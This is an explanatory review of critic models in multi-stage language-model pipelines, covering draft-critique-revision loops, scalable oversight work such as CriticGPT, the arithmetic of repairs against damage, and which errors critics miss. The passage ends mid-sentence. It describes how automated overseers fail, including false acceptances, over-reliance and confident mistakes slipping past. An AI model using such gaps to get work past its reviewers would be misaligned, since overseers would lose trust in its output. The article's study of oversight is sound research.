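# Critic models in multi-stage AI pipelines: how they check intermediate outputs and what they do to final quality

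## What a critic in a pipeline is

A multi-stage AI pipeline is a chain of calls to language models in which each call does one part of a job and passes its output to the next. One call might collect facts, another might do calculations on them, and a later one might write up the results. A critic is a model that examines some of this work before it moves to the next call or reaches the user, and returns a verdict, a written criticism or both. The generator is the model that produced the work, and the reviser is the model that changes it in response to the criticism. These terms name roles, and a single model can fill all three under different instructions. Generators are also called actors, executors or authors, and critics are also called reviewers, evaluators or verifiers.

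A stage is a step with its own output, and a handoff is the point where that output becomes the next stage's input. A gate is a check at a handoff that can stop or correct the work.

### One pipeline, step by step

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a four-stage pipeline that writes short financial reports. All four stages run on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, with separate instructions for each role. The Researcher takes exact figures from a company's filings with the US securities regulator. The Analyst receives only those figures and returns year-on-year changes and ratios. The Writer turns the Analyst's output into a narrative of 300 to 500 words. The Reviewer, which never receives the filings, checks whether the narrative is internally consistent.

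In their example of what can go wrong, the Researcher puts Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst computes an 8.3% increase from the false number. The Writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the report as well structured and soundly reasoned. The approval was reasonable given the evidence the Reviewer had, because the report is internally consistent and a cost figure about 13% too high is still plausible for a company in that industry.

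The Researcher, Analyst and Writer are generators, and the Reviewer is the critic. The pipeline has no reviser, so even if the Reviewer had spotted the false figure, no later stage could have corrected it.

### The loop of draft, criticism and revision

Where there is a reviser, the basic arrangement takes three lines. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, write it as three functions applied to a task x:

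- draft: y₀ = G(x)
- criticism: f = C(x, y₀)
- revision: y₁ = R(x, y₀, f)

The generator G receives only the task. The critic C receives the task and the draft, and the reviser R receives the task, the draft and the criticism.

One example is a scheduling problem. The task is to meet Ronald for 75 minutes between 9:30 and 11:30, then cross San Francisco and meet Nancy for 30 minutes between 11:15 and 12:00. The draft answer schedules Ronald from 9:30 to 10:30 and Nancy from 10:50 to 11:20. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters detected that Ronald's meeting was too short. A critic with 32 billion parameters also detected that Nancy's meeting began before she was free.

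If the reviser has only the small critic's comment, it might extend Ronald's meeting to 10:45 and move Nancy's back by the same 15 minutes, to 11:05, which is still ten minutes too early. The benchmark gives no credit for a plan that breaks any constraint, so the score would still be zero even though the criticism was true and useful. With both comments, the reviser has what it needs to move Nancy's meeting to 11:15. It could also find the problem with Nancy's meeting on its own, since it receives the task as well. This is one reason the quality of a criticism can differ from the quality of the final result.

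The loop can run more than once. In the version that *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made popular, the reviser's prompt contains every earlier draft and criticism so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

### What the designer has to decide

Pipelines differ in which model performs each of the three functions. Madaan and colleagues used a single model with three prompts. Yang and colleagues combined models of different sizes, for instance a large generator and reviser with a tiny critic. In Microsoft Copilot's research assistant, a GPT model from OpenAI writes the report and a Claude model from Anthropic gives it a second pass, according to Microsoft's support page. The same model serves as critic and reviser in this case. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, explains that the reviewing model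 examines the draft's sources, completeness and evidence, and then produces the improved report itself.

Another decision is whether the critic returns a verdict or comments. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) treats these as different tasks. Both take a question and an answer, but one returns yes or no on whether the answer contains flaws, and the other returns a criticism in words. In one example, the question asks for the setting of a story, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom. The verdict is that the answer is flawed, and the criticism is that it should mention that the setting is a video game (the king is "Minecraft Steve"). A gate that only blocks bad work can use the verdict alone, but a reviser needs the criticism.

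The wording of a criticism seems to matter more for some tasks than for others. Madaan and colleagues compared specific comments, generic ones (such as an instruction to make the code more efficient) and no comments. When the task was to rewrite a text with the opposite sentiment, the scores were 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. For speeding up code, they were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so the model achieved most of its score without any criticism.

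The designer also decides what the critic receives. Singh and Pawar's Reviewer got a finished narrative and no sources, and critics of code have often received only the lines that changed. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI gave a reviewing model the whole code repository and the ability to run programs, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Catching more problems usually means raising more false alarms, so an improvement in both suggests that missing information had caused much of the difficulty.

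Finally, pipelines differ in how many rounds they run and how they stop. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. Averaged over three models, the score for code optimisation rose from 22.0 for the first draft to 27.0 after one revision, then to 27.9 and 28.8, so most of the gain came from the first revision. A loop can stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the feedback indicates that no more work is needed. Under the second rule, the critic's feedback determines the number of rounds, and a critic that approves too easily will end the loop at the first draft.

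### Three meanings of "adversarial"

People often describe critics as adversarial, and they mean at least three different things by it.

The mildest form is a critic instructed to look for faults. OpenAI publishes a plugin that lets users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, request a review from OpenAI's Codex. The plugin's documentation, *Codex plugin for Claude Code*, lists a normal review and an "adversarial" one, described as a steerable challenge review. According to *codex-plugin-cc* (2026), the adversarial command has Codex question design decisions and pressure-test assumptions. The two reviews differ in their instructions, and nothing suggests that anyone trained Claude and Codex against each other.

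In machine learning research, "critic" more often refers to a model used in training. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), for example, a discriminator scores each slice of a model's reasoning. The scores serve as rewards for the reasoning model, and training updates both models together. Once training ends, the reasoning model produces answers without the discriminator, whereas a pipeline critic runs on each new task.

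The remaining meaning is debate, in which models argue against each other over a question, often before a judge. Debaters work side by side from the same facts, as Singh and Pawar point out, but a critic late in a pipeline may have only what earlier stages passed along.

### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

The training sense of the word comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, and people who build pipelines sometimes borrow the comparison; Anthropic's system of planner, generator and evaluator, for one, took its inspiration from them. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. A generator G turns random noise z into a sample, such as an image. A discriminator D looks at a sample x and returns one number, the probability that it came from the real data and not from G. Both networks play a game over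 the quantity

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x ranges over real samples and z over noise. Training adjusts D to make V larger and G to make it smaller, in alternating steps. Goodfellow and colleagues liken G to counterfeiters and D to the police.

A pipeline critic resembles the discriminator in a GAN in that one model produces, another judges, and the producer's later output depends on the judgement. But in most deployed pipelines no weights change while the system runs, although the critic may have been trained beforehand. The criticism is only text in the reviser's prompt. It improves one draft at most, and the generator is just as likely to make the same mistake later. The discriminator also estimates where a sample came from, while a pipeline critic has to judge whether the work is right, and machine-written work can be right.

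A pipeline critic differs most from a GAN's discriminator, D, in what counts as success. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, given enough capacity, the GAN game reaches its optimum when D returns ½ for every sample, because the generated samples have become indistinguishable from real ones. That is the goal for a GAN, but a pipeline critic is useless if its verdicts are no better than a coin toss, whatever the quality of the drafts.

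### Where the idea came from

Pipeline critics come from two lines of research, which *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes. Self-correction research uses criticism to improve the model's own answer. Scalable oversight research uses it to help people tell good answers from bad ones, especially when they would struggle to do so alone.

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI worked mainly on oversight. They trained models on human-written criticisms of summaries, then asked people to find as many faults as they could, with or without eight model-written criticisms. People with the criticisms found about 50% more faults. Because they might simply have accepted bad suggestions, the researchers also had writers plant a known flaw in some summaries. Assisted readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for unassisted readers, and the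 share of valid criticisms was similar in the two groups (71% against 73%). The models could also use criticisms to revise their own summaries, but only the larger models improved their summaries this way. When the researchers accounted for the computation used, generating several revisions without criticism and keeping the best looked like a stronger method, so even in this early work it was unclear whether the criticism itself was worth including.

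*Self-Refine* tested self-correction without the human involvement or training used in earlier work. Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks for GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all now long out of date. Gains varied widely by task. GPT-4's score for dialogue, which measured which response people preferred, rose from 25.4 to 74.6. In mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, the three models gained only 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, because ChatGPT's feedback on the maths was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, so the model could make some use of knowing it had made an error but could rarely detect one itself.

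CriticGPT, described by McAleese and colleagues, was built to help human judges evaluate code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and record them. Contractors then rated competing criticisms of the altered code, and the researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write criticisms that would earn high ratings. It caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each program. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial points more often than people did. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. The programs were short, and Trębacz and colleagues later wrote that CriticGPT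 had not been suitable for practical deployment.

### Why it matters for oversight, and how to score a critic

Saunders and colleagues worried about evaluators who do not check carefully. A model trained on such evaluators' ratings may learn to produce answers that look good but are wrong. By 2025 volume was also a problem, and Trębacz and colleagues write that the amount of machine-written code quickly outgrows what people can review thoroughly. As of October 2025, OpenAI's reviewing model was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, and it examined every change proposed inside the company. Trębacz and colleagues name over-reliance as a serious risk, since a team can start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Someone who uses a critic because they cannot check the work will also have difficulty noticing when the critic is wrong.

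A critic is usually tested on work already known to be correct or incorrect. Each verdict then has one of four outcomes: the critic accepts correct work, rejects correct work, accepts incorrect work, or rejects incorrect work.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Output is wrong | False acceptance | Detection |

In an invented example, a critic checks 100 drafts, of which 20 are wrong. It rejects 15 of the wrong drafts and 8 of the correct ones. Its detection rate, which many papers call recall, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. It falsely accepts the other 5 wrong drafts, or 25%, and falsely rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones, or 10%. Precision is the share of rejections that are justified, here 15 out of 23, or about 65%. A critic that rejects only one in ten correct drafts can therefore be wrong in about a third of its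 rejections, because correct drafts are more common than wrong ones.

Whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm depends on how the critic is used. Trębacz and colleagues let their deployed reviewer miss more errors to reduce false alarms, reasoning that programmers will bypass a noisy tool. For the automatic checks they use in training code-writing models, they prefer to catch more errors and accept more false alarms.

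The table scores a critic's verdicts, not the reasons for them. A critic that rejects a faulty program because of an imaginary bug therefore gets credit for a detection, even though a reviser that follows its advice will leave the real bug in place. McAleese and colleagues asked their raters separately whether a criticism caught the known bug and whether it made up others, because one criticism can do both.

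## How a critic's verdicts change final accuracy

A critic's verdict determines which drafts go to the reviser, and the reviser's changes then raise or lower accuracy. If every answer is either right or wrong, a round of review can affect accuracy only by turning wrong drafts into right ones (repairs) or right drafts into wrong ones (damage). The same design can therefore help in a pipeline where repairs outnumber damaged drafts and hurt in one where they don't.

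### The accounting identity

Let A be the generator's accuracy, meaning the share of drafts that are correct before review. The critic contributes its false-rejection rate, f, and its detection rate, r. Two more rates describe the reviser:

- d, the damage per false rejection: the share of rejected correct drafts that the reviser turns wrong
- q, the repairs per true rejection: the share of rejected wrong drafts that the reviser turns right

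Drafts that the critic accepts go through unchanged. The critic rejects a share f of the correct drafts and the reviser spoils a share d of those, so the correct drafts that survive make up A(1 − f d) of the total. Wrong drafts make up 1 − A of the total. The critic catches a share r of them and the reviser repairs a share q of the catch, which adds (1 − A) r q. Hence

new accuracy = A(1 − f d) + (1 − A) r q

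and, after subtracting A,

change in accuracy = (1 − A) r q − A f d.

This assumes nothing about how models behave and holds exactly for any batch of drafts with counted outcomes. Miscorrections do not appear in it because replacing one wrong answer with another does not change accuracy.

The hypothetical critic from the previous section rejected 15 of 20 wrong drafts and 8 of 80 correct ones. If the reviser repairs 6 of the 15 and spoils 4 of the 8, accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If it still repairs 6 but spoils all 8, accuracy falls to 78%, even though the critic's verdicts are the same.

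A gate with no reviser can withhold drafts but not fix them. Here it would pass 72 correct drafts and 5 wrong ones, so about 94% of the answers it passed would be correct, but 23 of the 100 tasks would end without an answer.

Several groups have arrived at the same identity. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, wrote it in terms of the chance that a right answer stays right, 1 − f d, and the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, r q. That version suits self-correction, where a model revises its answer without first issuing a separate verdict. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split these two chances into the four rates above. Below, r q is the overall repair rate and f d is the overall damage rate.

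### The break-even condition

Review raises accuracy when repairs outnumber damage, so when (1 − A) r q is greater than A f d. Rearranged, the condition is

(r q) / (f d) > A / (1 − A).

The right-hand side is the generator's odds of being correct, which are 1 at 50% accuracy, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The required ratio of overall repair rate to overall damage rate therefore rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, notes that at 95% accuracy no repair rate can make up for a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5%. Even a reviser that fixed every error would add only five percentage points at that accuracy.

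The invented critic and reviser have an overall repair rate of 30% and an overall damage rate of 5%. If those rates stay fixed while the generator improves, the results are as follows, in percentage points:

| Generator's accuracy | Gained by repairs | Lost to damage | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.0 | 2.5 | +12.5 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 4.75 | −3.25 |

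The break-even accuracy is r q / (r q + f d), here about 86%. Each further round with the same rates moves accuracy closer to this value, whether it starts above or below it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same recurrence to derive an upper limit on the accuracy that repeated self-correction can reach.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers and measured how often they repaired wrong answers and damaged right ones. On school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and damaged 19.1% of its right ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it had started at 17.4%, with 1,089 wrong answers to repair and only 230 right ones to damage. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B also repaired 35% of its wrong answers and damaged only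 5.4% of its right ones. But its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had started at 89.3%, with 349 wrong answers and 2,921 right ones.

The arithmetic is correct, but the starting accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had measured 71.0% on the same benchmark for an older Llama model of the same size. They had also measured 91.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 21.7% in Zhang's runs. Zhang's scores may be low because many first answers were cut off or came in a form that the scoring program could not read. Chen and colleagues show that such failures can make a model appear to have corrected itself without finding any mistake, because an unreadable first answer counts as wrong and a readable second one may count as right. They took reasoning that models had already written and forced it to end in a readable answer. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this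 closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the effect measured only on answers that were readable both before and after it. So Llama-3.1-8B's large gain is weak evidence that a small model can find its own errors.

### Why the rates do not stay fixed

The table above assumes that the rates stay constant as the generator improves, but they may not. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, both less accurate, corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. If a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to correct, review stops helping at a lower generator accuracy than the table suggests. The DeepSeek figure is rough, however, because it is based on only the 6% of answers the model got wrong.

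A second pass can improve even a highly accurate model if damage is close to zero. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested models on Boolean satisfiability, a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100% on a second pass, with no damage. Across the five models, damage on this task never exceeded 2.1% of all puzzles, whereas it reached 13.25% on harder reasoning and knowledge questions. Damage may well be lower because the solutions are easy to check, though the comparison rests on one type of puzzle.

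Instructions also affect how many right answers a model keeps and how many wrong ones it repairs, often both at once. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama3-8B, which had solved 71.0% of a set of arithmetic problems. When they simply asked the question again, the model kept 91.7% of its right answers and repaired 44.9% of its wrong ones, raising accuracy to 78.1%. A prompt that pushed it to look for errors produced the highest repair rate of the three, 47.9%, but the model kept only 77.7% of its right answers. Those rates imply an accuracy of about 69%, the lowest of the three and below where the model began.

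Better verdicts help only as far as the reviser can use them. With a perfect critic, r is 1 and f is 0, and the identity reduces to A + (1 − A) q. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested this case by truthfully telling five models whether each of their answers to four-choice questions was right. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary self-reflection, by amounts ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. The test was forgiving, because a model that ruled out its rejected answer and guessed among the other three would repair a third of its errors.

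Revisions rarely fix wrong answers in other settings too. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, covering both debate and self-correction. When a model changed an answer, the new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases. Most of these changes replaced one wrong answer with another, which doesn't lower accuracy, although the paper treats them as the main way such systems fail. GPT-4.1's changes on competition mathematics were wrong 84% of the time, but its accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 45.2% over the rounds of debate.

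### A simpler condition, and what it assumes

Four rates are a lot to estimate before building a pipeline. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, who studied critics in data cleaning, work with fewer. They describe the critic by one number p, the probability that it judges a draft correctly, and they use the same p for right drafts and wrong ones. The detection rate is then p and the false-rejection rate 1 − p. They also count every false rejection as damage, which sets d to 1. With these substitutions the break-even condition becomes

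(1 − A) p q > A (1 − p)

and, after dividing both sides by (1 − A)(1 − p),

p / (1 − p) × q > A / (1 − A).

A critic raises final accuracy only if its odds of being right, multiplied by the chance that a detected error gets fixed, exceed the generator's odds of being right. A critic that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4. If every detected error gets fixed, this critic helps any generator with an accuracy below 80%. If half get fixed, the limit drops to 67%, and if one in five gets fixed, it drops to 44%. Parmar and colleagues use fix rates of roughly 100% for removing a false alarm, 50% for repairing an entry with one obvious correction, and 20% for open-ended writing.

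Parmar and colleagues argue that a model is about as accurate when checking its own work as when producing it, which makes p close to A. The two odds in the condition then cancel, so self-review could improve accuracy only if q were greater than 1, which is impossible. At best, it could leave accuracy unchanged. Self-review can still help when a model is much better at checking an answer than at finding one, as the logic puzzles show.

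Parmar and colleagues report that the condition predicted the right direction for all nine of their task types and did not wrongly predict a benefit in any of 19 published comparisons. But in the comparisons they set out, they rated the critic's accuracy only as high or low and assigned q a rough value by type of task, so they tested a sensible rule of thumb and barely tested the formula itself.

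Using the same p for correct and faulty drafts can also give badly wrong estimates. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 models each reviewed 228 modules of chip-design code, half of them correct and half with a bug. Together they missed 59 bugs (about 4%) and rejected 325 correct modules (about 24%), for an average accuracy of 86%. Setting p = 0.86 in the formula would predict that only 14% of correct modules are rejected. In a pipeline where 90% of modules were correct, critics with the measured error rates would reject about 214 correct modules and 96 faulty ones in every thousand. The outcome would then depend on whether the reviser leaves correct code unchanged when a critic objects to it.

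### What totals conceal

Most published tests report accuracy before and after review. This gives the difference between how many answers the review corrected and how many it made wrong, but not either number. In the study by Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions went from 35.0% to 34.5% after a second pass. That pass changed 12.75% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so 26% of the results changed.

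Reitich examines what can be inferred from the number of correct answers before and after review, using results that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 arithmetic problems at first and 183 after reviewing its own work. It could have corrected anywhere from none to all of its nine wrong answers while changing between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, so the totals don't determine how many it corrected. When the experimenters let GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers, it reached 195. It could not change any right answers in that test, so it must have corrected exactly four of the nine.

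### Three critics reviewing the same solutions

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked the outcome of every rejection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems of similar difficulty once each and got 52 right. Every correct answer was a plain number, so a program marked the solutions. Three critics then reviewed them: the same Gemini model, OpenAI's mid-sized gpt-oss-20b, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems itself. All three reviewed the same solutions, so luck in the first drafts could not favour one critic over another. Without seeing the correct answers, each critic accepted a solution or rejected it with a written criticism. After each rejection, Gemini revised the solution once.

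Tanveer sorted the rejections into repairs, damage, miscorrections and cases where the revised answer was the same as before:

| | Gemini (self-review) | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected, of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| – repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – miscorrected | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| – answer unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct solutions rejected, of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| – damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
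| – answer unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct at the end, of 100 | 58 | 64 | 52 |

For self-review, f = 18/52, d = 3/18, r = 41/48 and q = 9/41, so f d = 3/52 and r q = 9/48. The identity gives a final accuracy of 0.52 × (1 − 3/52) + 0.48 × 9/48 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. For gpt-oss-20b, it gives 0.52 + 0.48 × 12/48 = 0.64. Llama accepted nearly everything, and neither of its two rejections changed an answer, so accuracy stayed at 52%. In one case, it restated a faulty argument approvingly and endorsed an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133.

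Self-review had the highest detection rate, 0.85 against 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b, but produced half the gain. Part of the reason is that it rejected 59 of 100 solutions, and only 69% of those rejections were justified, compared with 96% of gpt-oss-20b's 28. Its justified rejections also led to a repair less often, 22% of the time against 44%. Of the final difference of six answers, three came from gpt-oss-20b's extra repairs and three from the damage that self-review caused.

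According to Tanveer, the higher a critic's detection rate, the less useful it was. That fits the two better critics, but Llama had the lowest detection rate and produced no gain.

Self-review is less safe than its three damaged answers suggest. It rejected 18 correct solutions, but in 15 of those cases Gemini, as reviser, returned its original answer. In one of the other three, the critic objected that 17 sets of three points need not define 17 different circles, and Gemini changed its correct answer of 17 to 7. Had Gemini changed its answer after all 18 false rejections, the final score would have been 43, compared with 52 without any review. Tanveer notes that every false rejection the reviser acted on produced a wrong answer, but this was almost inevitable because each problem has only one correct number. In this design, d therefore measures only how often the reviser changes a correct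 answer after a false rejection. A low value isn't evidence of a good critic, and it could rise sharply if a more compliant model replaced the reviser.

Gemini changed its answer after 32 of the 41 justified rejections but only 3 of the 18 unjustified ones, so it was itself filtering out most of the critic's mistakes. The formula from Parmar and colleagues doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the reviser's willingness to act scales gains and harm equally. The two critics judged answers with almost equal overall accuracy, 75% for Gemini and 78% for gpt-oss-20b. With these values for p and the measured values of q, the formula correctly predicts that gpt-oss-20b should help, but it predicts that self-review should lose about five points, when it actually gained six.

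The 12-point gain from gpt-oss-20b is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005), since 12 answers improved and none got worse. The six-point gain from self-review could be chance (p = 0.146), and so could the difference in final accuracy between these two critics (p = 0.238). The evidence that they differ in false rejections is much stronger. Self-review rejected 17 correct solutions that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and the reverse never happened.

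Tanveer calls the experiment a controlled pilot, which seems right, since it used one generator, one round of revision and one critic prompt, and its restriction to numeric answers excluded proofs. A provider's limit on tokens per minute had been cutting off gpt-oss-20b's reviews, so Tanveer gave all three critics only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. Critics that could not see the opening steps may have rejected sound work or missed early mistakes. Even with the shorter input, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unusable and counted as acceptances. Tanveer notes that this can only have lowered its measured detection rate. It can also only have lowered its false-rejection rate, which may therefore be low partly because some reviews were never finished.

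## Which errors critics find and which they miss

A critic's detection rate depends on the task, the generator and the kind of mistake, so a rate from one pipeline may not hold in another. People often expect a high rate because checking an answer seems easier than producing one, and for some tasks it clearly is. Solving x³ + 2x = 33 takes algebra or trial and error, but checking x = 3 takes one line, since 27 + 6 = 33. Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a completed grid, even one they couldn't have solved. Other tasks have no such shortcut, and the critic may need to know nearly as much as the generator.

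### Where checking is easier than producing

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and critics on nine sets of problems. They measured a critic's gain as the share of the answers it accepted that were correct, minus the solver's accuracy. The gain was larger for sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for common sense, social science and specialist science. Their explanation is that judging a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

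For facts, that explanation is only partly right. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts (for example, that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari) and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to judge whether a stated fact was right before they could supply it themselves. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to recall the original facts declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

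Real facts show a similar pattern. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right about half the time. When they proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. If a critic with those rates checked drafts that were right half the time, about 87% of the drafts it accepted would be right. The advantage of checking over recall disappeared for facts too obscure for the model to recognise and for facts so well covered that it could recall them.

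The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Lu and colleagues' knowledge questions were largely multiple choice, so the solver only had to recognise the right answer among the options, which left little for a critic to add. The basketball result may also somewhat overstate the critic's ability, because the experimenters supplied the wrong scores. A generator's own mistakes could be more believable, especially to a critic that is the same model.

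Critics are particularly prone to missing out-of-date facts. Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to a question the models had already learned. The models then gave only the new answer when asked the question, but still accepted the old answer when asked to check it. New information rarely comes with a statement that the old information is wrong, so a critic working from memory could easily approve an outdated figure. More reasoning did not noticeably improve overall checking accuracy in the commercial models, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

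Results on images are mixed. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models answering questions about medical images often accepted wrong answers. They did better when they had to identify a visible feature that would distinguish the proposed answer from the alternatives and base their verdict on it. In *When to Rethink* (2026), a separate judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on answers from two small vision models. This raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, and larger judges helped more. Narrow questions seem to be easier still. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), experts checked a model's answers to a sample of 210 specific questions about what images showed and found 95% correct. A critic of image-based work may therefore do better with several small questions than with one about the whole answer, although these studies used different images and models.

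### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired 15 generators with 15 critics. The same models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, filled both roles. They are all old by now, but the design separates the generator's effect from the critic's. There were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 in verbal reasoning. Each critic received a problem and a worked answer, without the answer key, and returned a verdict.

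Strong generators fail mainly on hard problems, which alone could make their errors look harder to detect. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues compared detection rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer from each generator.

Critics accepted most correct answers from every generator, mostly at rates above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest generators. The share of wrong answers they caught fell sharply as generators improved. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The second figure may be lower partly because both models are from the Qwen family, but detection declined for nearly every critic in all three subjects.

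Critics catch fewer errors from strong generators, apparently because weak generators make more obvious ones. Weak generators contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or never reach a final answer. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for these faults in 98,782 wrong answers, and it found fewer of them as generators got stronger. A strong generator might overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from there, leaving no inconsistency for a critic to find. Errors in the answer keys could also explain some of the decline in detection, since a strong model that disagrees with the key is more likely to be right than a weak one.

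Falling detection is therefore another reason, besides errors that are harder to correct, why review can stop helping sooner than fixed rates would suggest.

Harder problems made critics reject more correct answers, while detection of wrong answers showed no clear trend. Critics often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and on hard problems their own solutions were often wrong. GPT-4o made such a mistake in 39.1% of its false rejections on the hard set.

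A critic that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than a coin toss when there are few possible answers. Suppose a question has three options and the critic always picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct answer. When the generator is also wrong, the two will pick the same wrong option about half the time, and the critic will accept it. The critic therefore misjudges every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones, so its average accuracy across the two groups is about 25%.

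Skill at solving problems helped critics most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, even the better critics levelled off at about 65% accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve almost all of the easiest problems, but their accuracy as critics on those problems differed by about 10 points. Evidently, a model that can solve a problem may still misjudge someone else's solution to it.

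### Omissions, contradictions and plausible mistakes

Missing material is harder to notice than wrong material. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took explanations of moral judgements about 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short text. They left some explanations intact and altered the others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Six vision-language models did the same task.

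| Fault in the explanation | Detected by people | Detected by models (range over six) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

About 16% of people also reported an error in explanations that had none, so people's true sensitivity to omissions is lower than the 39% figure suggests. Asking a model to check each explanation five times did not solve the problem. The model detected contradictions in every attempt and caught invented details in 95.6% of attempts, but it detected omissions in only 28.4%. It missed 58% of the omissions in all five attempts.

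A critic can point to the words that contain a contradiction or an invention, but to find an omission it has to work out what should have been there. Some readers may also have considered a missing step too obvious to need stating, which is more likely with everyday moral judgements than with something like a financial report. Omissions were also the most common fault in the explanations the models wrote themselves.

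The way a mistake was presented also affected people, who detected 50% of errors when the wording was hedged but only 41% when it was confident. Park and colleagues do not report whether a confident tone has the same effect on model critics.

Plausible wrong details, like Singh and Pawar's Boeing figure, are harder to catch than implausible ones. In a similar test, Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a certain song had held a certain position on the American singles chart in a certain week. Models correctly rejected a random top-ten song more often than one that had held that position the week before or after. The difference shrank when the song had held the position in a more distant week. By the same logic, a critic of a financial report would probably miss a figure from the wrong year more often than one with a misplaced decimal point.

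### How recent models perform on proofs

Mathematical proofs are a demanding test, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by invalid reasoning. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts marked each one as valid or invalid and identified the errors. Eleven models then reviewed the proofs, including the following six:

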